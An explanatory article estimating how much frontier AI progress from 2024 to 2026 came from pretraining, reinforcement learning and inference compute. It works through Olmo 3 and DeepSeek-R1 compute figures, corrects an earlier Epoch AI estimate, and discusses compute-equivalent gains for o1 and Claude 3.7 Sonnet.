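# How much of frontier AI progress from 2024 to 2026 came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute

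## The three places where compute is spent

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. People in the industry call the most capable current models the frontier. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Since late 2024, they have also used computation, or "compute", to improve results in two other ways. They train models by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics problems, and they let the finished model work longer on each question.

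Models have improved quickly since then, but the three methods came into use together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The answer affects what progress costs and how long it can continue. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that growth in compute explained most of the progress up to then, and whether that still holds also depends on the answer.

### One model, from raw text to an answer

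Frontier developers publish little about their training, so the clearest example is a smaller model, Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the Olmo 3 models in late 2025 with their data, code and intermediate versions from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory built them.

Work on it began with pretraining. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each next token. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The Olmo team did this over 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. This took nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed,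 one on selected material for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to answer people's questions helpfully.

Researchers measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. For Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

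All training after this point is called post-training. The Olmo team first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, in which long chains of reasoning lead to an answer. This is still next-token prediction, but on more carefully chosen text. The team then trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass certain tests. A model that has learned through RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers is called a reasoning model.

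Most of the compute in RL goes into producing rollouts, and comparatively little into learning from them. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured this for Olmo 3 Think. Its rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy that the team spent on preference tuning and RL together. The GPUs that do the learning sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts to arrive. Even so, these two stages needed only about 97,000 GPU-hours, against 1.12 million for everything before them. (The share would look different in FLOP, since RL makes poorer use of the hardware.)

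Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. The model writes its chain of thought and its answer one token at a time. Each token takes less compute than in training because the model doesn't learn from it. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, it takes about a third as much, or two FLOP per parameter. A 10,000-token answer from Olmo 3 Think therefore takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 1.65 billion such answers would use as much compute as the model's pretraining run.

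Training is a one-time cost, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model. The Allen Institute paid for the training, which Ettinger and colleagues priced at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour for the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Whoever downloads the model pays to run it. A company such as OpenAI pays for both, and recovers the cost of inference from subscriptions and charges per token. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, and Epoch AI calculated from that figure that a year of inference cost about as much as a year of training. If a model needs ten times as many tokens to reach its best scores, every answer at that level costs ten times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that more sales spread out the cost of training but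 do not lower the inference cost of each answer.

Developing a model also takes compute that comparisons between models seldom include. Published figures for training compute nearly always refer to the final training run, which produced the released model. For the Olmo 3 family, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and trials of different settings took 82% of all GPU-hours. They cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for only 10 to 23% of research and development compute at three large AI companies.

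### Why the charts have a logarithmic axis

Imagine a benchmark, that is, a fixed set of test questions, with scores from 0 to 100. A model scores 20 on it after one unit of training compute, 35 after 10 units, 50 after 100, 65 after 1,000 and 80 after 10,000. On an ordinary chart the first four points crowd against the left edge, the fifth lies far off to the right, and the curve between them looks like progress grinding to a halt. If each step along the axis multiplies compute by ten, the same five points form a straight line:

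score = 20 + 15 × log₁₀(compute)

The line is easier to read and extend, and its slope, here 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, gives a single number for comparison. It also makes it easy to miss how quickly the compute required grows. The first 15 points take 9 additional units of compute, and the last 15 take 9,000. Each additional point requires increasing total compute by about 17%.

Real curves often have roughly this shape. Epoch AI finds it in OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models and in a chart for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, Epoch knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training. The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, if only because no score can exceed 100. Ord interprets the straight stretches as the middle of an S-shaped curve.

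How much a tenfold increase adds to total training compute depends on where it starts. Ord works through the arithmetic for RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, which a developer will hardly notice. If RL already uses as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, though the gain in score may be identical.

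### Scale and quality, invention and amount, length and skill

A developer can also raise the line itself, so that a model scores higher with the same compute. If a new technique adds 15 points at every level of compute on the imaginary benchmark, it raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and researchers would say that it has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. So "better pretraining" may mean a bigger run, or better data and methods in a run of the same size.

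Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the contributions of data and model recipes to this second kind of improvement. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training dataset and a public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other technical settings). They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave as much improvement as using 12.0 times the compute, and newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Patel and Han warn against applying this ratio to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and much of the work on recipes made very large runs possible, a benefit that small-scale experiments cannot measure.

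That last point weakens the distinction between scale and quality but does not remove it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that many measured gains from better algorithms depend on the amount of compute, so some apparent algorithmic progress may result from growing compute budgets. Scaling up without better methods can also give disappointing results. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but assessments did not place it markedly above smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked their improved methods.

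It is similarly easy to confuse using RL with spending a lot of compute on it. The Allen Institute applied RL with checkable answers to two versions of Olmo 3 32B, Think and the quicker-answering Instruct. Morrison and colleagues report that the learning step processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct, a 33-fold difference. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively even though Epoch AI estimates that it received less than 0.01% as much compute in RL as in pretraining. But Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on chains of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so it learned by imitation some of the abilities that OpenAI had spent compute to develop. A jump in scores when a company first adopts RL is therefore poor evidence about what the next tenfold increase in RL compute will bring.

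RL may help a reasoning model use each token of its chain of thought better, or it may let the model write a much longer chain and keep benefiting where an older model would have lost track of its reasoning. Comparing the two models at equal chain length separates these effects. Ord did this for the first reasoning models and found some gain at equal length and a larger one from the longer chains, which RL had made useful. The gain at equal length takes compute only once, during training, while the gain from longer chains also takes extra inference compute for every question.

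The common dispute over whether post-training or compute drives progress is partly about words. After the first release of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and called the improved model Olmo 3.1 Think. The improvement came from post-training, since the base model didn't change, but it also came from compute, since the developer simply did more of the same training. Both answers are correct because post-training is the stage where the improvement happened and compute is what the developer used more of at that stage.

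The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model, and credits 18 months of gains to post-training and growing RL compute. OpenAI has not confirmed that claim. If it is right, the period supports both the view that post-training drove progress and the view that compute did, as long as compute includes RL. A count of pretraining FLOP alone would have shown almost no change.

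### A question that can be tested

A better question names two models. What changed between them, and what would the score have been had only one of those things changed?

Even this may have more than one correct answer. Suppose that last year's base model scores 20 without RL and 40 with it, while this year's scores 30 without RL and 70 with it. A developer who moves from the old base without RL to the new base with it gains 50 points. RL adds 20 points to the old base, or two fifths of that gain, but 40 points to the new one, or four fifths. The share depends on the base model because, in this example, a better base makes RL more effective. There is some reason to expect this in practice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's capabilities and that RL and prompting bring them out. If he is right, the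 gain from RL depends on the base model, and anyone who claims that "RL gave 60% of the gain" needs to specify which base model they assume.

Settling the question requires all four scores, and outsiders usually have only two. Researchers who train their own small models can measure the other two. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, treats model size, number of pretraining tokens and RL compute as three separate settings. At the frontier, only the developer could run the missing combinations, and it has little commercial reason to run full RL training on a base model it has already replaced.

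Developers also say little about the combinations they did run. When OpenAI published its charts for o1, it left the numbers off the compute axis. When Epoch AI tried in 2025 to estimate how much RL compute frontier models had used, it had to rely on a tenfold ratio between o1 and o3, an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive. Measures of how well a base model predicts text are normally closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI published such measures in November 2026, and Pachocki conceded that they would help competitors. He attributes their steep recent improvement mostly to long-term "research and compute investments", but does not say how much came from each. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026),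 written for the evaluation organisation METR, discusses what further data would be needed to interpret the series.

A company may also change the base model, the data, the RL tasks, the length of thinking and the harness (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and repeated attempts) all at once between releases. Any of these changes can move a benchmark score, so outsiders have to look for cases in which a developer happened to change one thing much more than the others, as the Allen Institute did between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1.

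## DeepSeek-R1 and how to count reinforcement-learning compute

DeepSeek-R1 comes close to such a case. DeepSeek built it from the same base model as its earlier V3, but with new post-training, most of it RL. R1 was released on 20 January 2025 and scored about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also explained its methods in far more detail than OpenAI did, which makes R1 the best documented of the early reasoning models.

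Published figures for DeepSeek-R1's RL compute differ by a factor of five. In 2025 Epoch AI put it at about 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, but that estimate relied on a guess that turned out to be wrong. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75%, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 5%. Both are correct, but the 5% covers all of R1's post-training, not just RL.

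### How DeepSeek trained R1

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token. Only active parameters are used in computation, so we count compute using 37 billion.

DeepSeek's report on the project, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. For R1-Zero, the company applied RL directly to the base model. At each training step the model received 32 questions in mathematics, coding, science or logic, and wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked every answer and gave it a reward, r. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

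A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 separately. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand cleaned-up chains of thought, then applied RL. It had the resulting model write solutions to a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. Then it fine-tuned the original V3-Base on these and 200,000 other examples, and applied RL again.

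### Eight FLOP per parameter per token

Generating a rollout costs the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition.

Learning from the rollout costs more. The training program runs the text through the model again, for another 2 FLOP, and then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about 4 FLOP, because at every layer the program has to work out how the result depends on the layer's inputs and also how it depends on the layer's parameters. Learning thus costs 6 FLOP, as in pretraining. If the model learns once from every token it writes, the total is

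RL compute ≈ (2 + 6) × active parameters × tokens generated

DeepSeek had not stated the number of tokens when R1 came out, so Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* reconstructed it. DeepSeek's charts suggested about 8,000 steps and an average rollout of 4,000 tokens. For the number of rollouts per step, Epoch borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, with 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each. Multiplying these gives about 2.1 trillion tokens, and the formula turns them into

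8 × 37 billion × 2.1 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch's own figure for R1's reinforcement-learning compute is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). Epoch rounds this down to 3 × 10²⁴, which puts reinforcement learning at 20% of pretraining compute.

The close match is partly luck, because Epoch calculated its 8 FLOP differently. V3's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones, needs an unusually large amount of computation. Once the preceding text is about 5,000 tokens long, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do. Epoch therefore counted 4 FLOP for generation instead of 2. For learning, it counted only the 4 FLOP of the backward pass, without a second run through the text. Including both the extra attention computation and the second run would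 bring the total to about 10. For much longer rollouts, the rule of thumb underestimates compute by more.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplementary material revealed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

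The revised *DeepSeek-R1* also gives the breakdown. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. The two training figures match the hardware that DeepSeek describes, since 512 GPUs running for 198 hours make 101,376 GPU-hours, and 512 running for 80 hours make 40,960.

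According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip. R1-Zero's run took 3.8% as many, and rounding the run to 100,000 GPU-hours gives the published 3.75%. The textbook's 5% comes from dividing all 147,000 GPU-hours by the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used for V3 as a whole.

Comparing GPU-hours with Epoch's estimate requires a conversion:

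FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the model's arithmetic reaches. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. At peak speed for all 101,000 hours, R1-Zero's chips would have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit or 5.5 × 10²³ in 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are below Epoch's estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and real training runs stay far below peak speed, so the estimate must have been much too high.

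The error lies mainly in the number of rollouts. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 per step, but DeepSeek generated 512 (32 × 16). Epoch had named this number as its largest uncertainty, though the alternative it suggested would only have halved the estimate. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that. Even if every rollout had reached its limit, the total would have been 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Epoch's figure. At Epoch's average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, the total would have been 21 billion tokens, which would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. The true average was probably higher, since answers became much longer when DeepSeek raised the limit.

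DeepSeek's figures also fit the time the run took. The company generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 steps. In a run of 198 hours, each such cycle lasted about 18 minutes. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second, and at that speed a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. (One detail does not fit. DeepSeek says that training went through its questions 1.6 times, but 10,400 steps of 32 questions would be about four passes through the 80,000 or so reasoning questions that it describes.)

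GPU-hours give a second estimate of the FLOP used in R1-Zero's RL. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for RL in the body of their article, but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The higher range gives 1.8 to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5 to 2.2% of pretraining, and the lower range gives 0.1 to 1.1%. These utilisation rates weren't measured, but the results overlap with the estimate from rollouts. R1-Zero's RL therefore probably used 0.2 to 2% as many FLOP as pretraining, though it used 3.8% as many GPU-hours.

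So RL looks larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP, the reverse of what Epoch's 20% suggested:

share in FLOP = share in GPU-hours × (RL utilisation ÷ pretraining utilisation)

Epoch calculated that V3's pretraining ran at about 23% of the chips' 8-bit peak. If RL had run equally efficiently, its share would be 3.8% in both units. Epoch's estimate in dollars was much less wrong than its estimate in FLOP. It expected the RL to cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek's two training entries total $284,000. Epoch had assumed far too many tokens but also far too high a utilisation, and these errors partly cancelled in the dollar estimate.

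GPU-hours measure RL's cost to a developer better than FLOP do, because the developer pays for a chip even when it is idle. Comparisons with older estimates of training compute require FLOP, the unit most of those estimates use.

The correction also affects estimates for o1, because Epoch AI used R1 as a guide to that model. OpenAI had reported a tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3. Epoch reasoned that RL compute was probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, partly because R1 had used more than 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero probably used less than that. If o1's RL compute was close to R1-Zero's, RL had more room to grow than Epoch's reasoning suggested before it could rival pretraining, as it later did in Grok 4 and Cursor's Composer.

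### Where the formula and the bill part ways

The formula assumes that the model learns from everything it writes. Suppose that all 16 answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong. Every reward then equals the average, A is zero for each answer, and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* includes "zero-variance filtering", which removes such groups. If the model learns from only a fraction f of its tokens, the cost is

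(2 + 6f) × active parameters × tokens generated

If half the tokens are discarded, the total is 5 FLOP per token generated, or 10 per token used for learning. If the model learns from only one token in ten, the total rises to 26 FLOP per token used for learning. An outsider who knows only how many tokens entered the learning step will therefore underestimate the compute.

Low utilisation has a different cause, which is that rollouts are generated one token at a time. The chip must finish each token before starting the next, and must read the parameters from memory again for each one, whereas in the learning step it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. Generating many rollouts at once lets them share each memory read, but once the short ones finish, the chips are left waiting for a few long ones. DeepSeek had the model predict several tokens ahead partly to shorten this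 wait. Time spent waiting, whether for memory or for long rollouts, adds to GPU-hours but not to FLOP.

Converting GPU-hours to FLOP depends on the number format, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones and an operation counts as one FLOP in either format. For R1-Zero, using the peak 8-bit speed instead of the peak 16-bit speed raises the converted total by half. Some runs use both formats, so neither peak speed is right for the whole run. For example, Nvidia generated the rollouts for its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra in 8-bit and updated the parameters in 16-bit, according to Epoch AI.

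RL may also require running models other than the one being trained. GRPO discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself, and this copy also has to process every rollout. That adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 10. PPO, an older method, also trains a second model to predict the reward. This model is usually of similar size, so it would add about 6 more. DeepSeek chose GRPO partly to avoid this extra compute.

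R1-Zero's graders used little compute by comparison. Programs compared final answers with known solutions or ran the model's code against tests, without taking up GPU memory. They could be slow, so DeepSeek ran them while the GPUs were doing other work. Such grading adds no FLOP to the count, and it adds few GPU-hours unless the tests take so long that the GPUs run out of work. DeepSeek says it had not applied RL to software engineering on a large scale because evaluations took a long time. For general questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek graded R1 with reward models, one of which had the same architecture as R1, but it used them only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

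Models other than the one being trained can also take up most of the hardware. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes RL on conversations in which one language model simulates the user and two others judge the result. Of the eight GPUs, two trained the assistant, two ran the simulated user and four ran the judges. The assistants had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and the judges had 24 and 32 billion. Applying the formula to the assistant alone would leave out the computation on the other six GPUs.

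Supervised fine-tuning used less compute. R1's 805,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in all, and DeepSeek went through its fine-tuning data two or three times. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is between 1.9 and 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of pretraining. It would have taken at most 2,300 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pretraining. Epoch AI called this amount negligible, which is true compared with 2 trillion tokens of RL, but it is at least a third of the lowest estimate for R1-Zero. Fine-tuning used so little compute mainly because other models had already done the compute-intensive work of producing the examples.

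### Learning from another model's reasoning

R1 itself is an example. DeepSeek trained it starting from V3-Base rather than R1-Zero, which contributed only outputs that DeepSeek cleaned up to make the first fine-tuning examples. The model from the next round of RL also contributed only its outputs, the 600,000 solutions it generated. The final R1's parameters went through only 1,700 steps of RL, against 10,400 for R1-Zero.

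DeepSeek tested the model after the large fine-tuning stage and before those last 1,700 steps. The model had then received no RL of its own, but it scored 78.1% on AIME, level with R1-Zero's 77.9%. The final RL raised this to 79.8%. It improved general helpfulness more, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to everyday requests, from 62.1 to 87.6. The fine-tuning took only a few thousand GPU-hours, but its examples passed on what the earlier models had learned by RL, so the intermediate model's AIME score doesn't show that fine-tuning can replace RL.

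Press coverage of the disclosure can easily leave out the cost of the earlier models. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* says that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, but those 80 hours account for only $82,000 of the $294,000. Most of the rest went to R1-Zero.

When the teacher model belongs to another company, the developer's compute total does not include the teacher's compute. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This fine-tuning involved no RL, so the RL share of compute for these reasoning models is zero.

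Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on examples generated by R1, then with RL. It reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage, close to the 142,000 H800-hours that DeepSeek spent training R1-Zero and R1. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation at a 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model is derived from Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so RL compute was about 0.4% of pretraining compute. However, 30% utilisation is typical of pretraining, and at Denain and Wu's 5 to 20% the RL share would fall to between 0.06 and 0.25%. The share is low partly because Llama 3.1 405B took twelve times as much pretraining compute as V3.

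For Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch counted rollouts instead. Microsoft trained the model for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch estimated the average attempt at 10,000 tokens, using the middle of a graph, which gives 460 million tokens in total. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adding 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation raises it to 5 × 10¹⁹, still under 0.01% of pretraining. R1-Zero's training used over a hundred times as many rollouts. But the count for Phi excludes the RL compute OpenAI used on its teacher, o3-mini, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If that only matched the lowest estimate for R1-Zero, including it would make Phi's RL compute more than a hundred times larger.

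There are three defensible ways to count the compute behind reasoning that a student model learns from a teacher. The narrowest count includes only the student's own training, which is what its developer pays for. A broader count adds the compute used to generate the examples, including rejected ones, as DeepSeek did with its 5,000 GPU-hours. The broadest also adds the teacher's training. A study of what RL contributed to a model's abilities should use the broadest count, since the student would have had nothing to imitate without the teacher's RL. But a teacher can have many students, and adding its full training compute to each of them would count the same run many times.

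The problem can also affect pretraining. Epoch AI points out that correct solutions from reasoning models can serve as training data for later models, including ones that do not reason at length. It suspects that xAI did this for the non-reasoning version of Grok 3, which did well on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately use synthetic data to pretrain V3-Base, but the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Some of what a developer counts as pretraining therefore passes on the results of another developer's post-training.

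### Adding the experiments

The R1 figures given so far leave out the work that led up to the successful runs. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and does not say how many hours this took. The V3 figure likewise excludes earlier research and tests of the architecture, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* objected in January 2025 to treating the V3 figure as the cost of the model. It estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and noted that V3's attention mechanism had taken months to develop.

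RL may need more experiments relative to its final run than pretraining does, because developers know less about how to set it up. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage of Olmo 3 several times with different settings. The research behind *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its largest run. By 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a single experiment on RL methods could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero.

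Denain and Wu tried to measure how much of a company's total spending on research compute goes to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For each company, Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the cost of training the models released over a year that began one quarter later. They calculated that cost by converting estimates of each model's training FLOP into dollars, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and any unknown training compute. For OpenAI, they used Epoch's earlier estimate for 2024.

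| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs include both pretraining and post-training, and their share of each company's total cost is uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's total falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's total covers only computing services that it bought from others. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs would probably make up a larger share in FLOP than in dollars.

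Denain and Wu also wondered whether companies behind the frontier can spend less on experiments by copying what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The main result still holds for all three, and it limits what a count of final runs can show about progress. If three quarters or more of the spending goes on other work, a model's RL share describes at most a quarter of what its developer paid for.

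DeepSeek has not published comparable totals, so nobody outside the company can work out R1's RL share with experiments included. That share could be higher or lower than in the final runs, depending on whether DeepSeek's experiments were mostly about RL or pretraining. The most complete figure for the compute used to turn V3-Base into R1 is 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of pretraining. The table compares it with the alternatives. FLOP estimates that don't start from GPU-hours use the rule of thumb, without the extra compute for attention.

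| What counts as R1's RL | Amount | Compared with | Share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate of early 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | V3 pretraining, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20% | Epoch AI |
| R1-Zero's actual number of rollouts, at 4,000 tokens each | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | V3 pretraining, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2% | *DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI |
| The same rollouts, all at maximum length | 6 × 10²² FLOP | V3 pretraining, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
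| R1-Zero's GPU-hours, at 5–20% utilisation | 2–7 × 10²² FLOP | V3 pretraining, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.5–2.2% | *DeepSeek-R1*, Denain and Wu |
| Training of R1 only, without R1-Zero | 41,000 GPU-hours | V3 pretraining, 2.66 million GPU-hours | 1.5% | *DeepSeek-R1*, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| R1-Zero only | 101,000 GPU-hours | V3 pretraining, 2.66 million GPU-hours | 3.8% | same |
| R1-Zero and R1 | 142,000 GPU-hours | V3 pretraining, 2.66 million GPU-hours | 5.3% | same |
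| R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of fine-tuning data | 147,000 GPU-hours | V3 pretraining, 2.66 million GPU-hours | 5.5% | same |
| The same | 147,000 GPU-hours | All final training of V3 and R1, 2.94 million GPU-hours | 5.0% | same |
| All of the above plus experiments | not published | All research compute, not published | unknown | none |

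## The first reasoning models: better training or longer thinking?

DeepSeek's figures for R1 show how little compute RL could take, but not how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from that training and how much comes from the longer answers it then writes. Researchers have mostly studied this with two pairs of models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 (released in full in December 2024), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). They treat the newer model in each pair as the older one with RL for reasoning added.

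Three benchmarks provide most of the evidence. MATH level 5 has 1,324 hard competition problems, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME has problems in the style of the AIME competition. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reports scores on these benchmarks, in that order, of 57%, 55% and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91%, 79% and 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 scored 95%, 77% and 73%.

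### Converting a score into compute

In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to score as well as o1. This quantity is called a compute-equivalent gain.

To calculate it, they take a family of models from one developer and collect each model's pretraining compute and its score on a benchmark. Through these points they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of compute. They then look for the point on the curve where the score equals that of the reasoning model. The compute at that point is what an ordinary model would supposedly need to do as well. Finally, they divide it by the compute of the older model:

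compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute that would match the new score ÷ pretraining compute of the older model

Suppose the older model took 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 50%, while the reasoning model scores 77%. If the curve reaches 77% at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times as much compute, the gain is 10.

For o1 on GPQA Diamond, Ho and Berg found a gain of about 9. They repeated the calculation for the other two benchmarks, for o1-preview and o1 with less thinking, and for the Claude pair. The results for Claude ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and those for the OpenAI models were broadly similar. On these benchmarks, they say, reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They also think the reasoning models needed little extra training compute, most likely less than 20% more than their predecessors.

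The result depends heavily on how steeply scores rise with training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute, across models from many developers. The May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored about 49%, 28 points below o1. At that rate, closing the gap would take roughly 200 times the training compute, and closing the 24-point gap between the Claude models would take 100 times the training compute.

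Ho and Berg's figure for o1 is probably so much lower partly because OpenAI's later models had better methods as well as more compute. A curve through their scores attributes the gains from both to compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates how much would be needed to match o1. Ho and Berg acknowledge that ignoring other algorithmic progress may have made their estimate too low. The 12-point trend isn't reliable either, because nobody knows whether it stays straight so far beyond the models it is based on. Even the starting point is uncertain, since Epoch AI listed GPT-4o's training compute as "not known" in its benchmark data.

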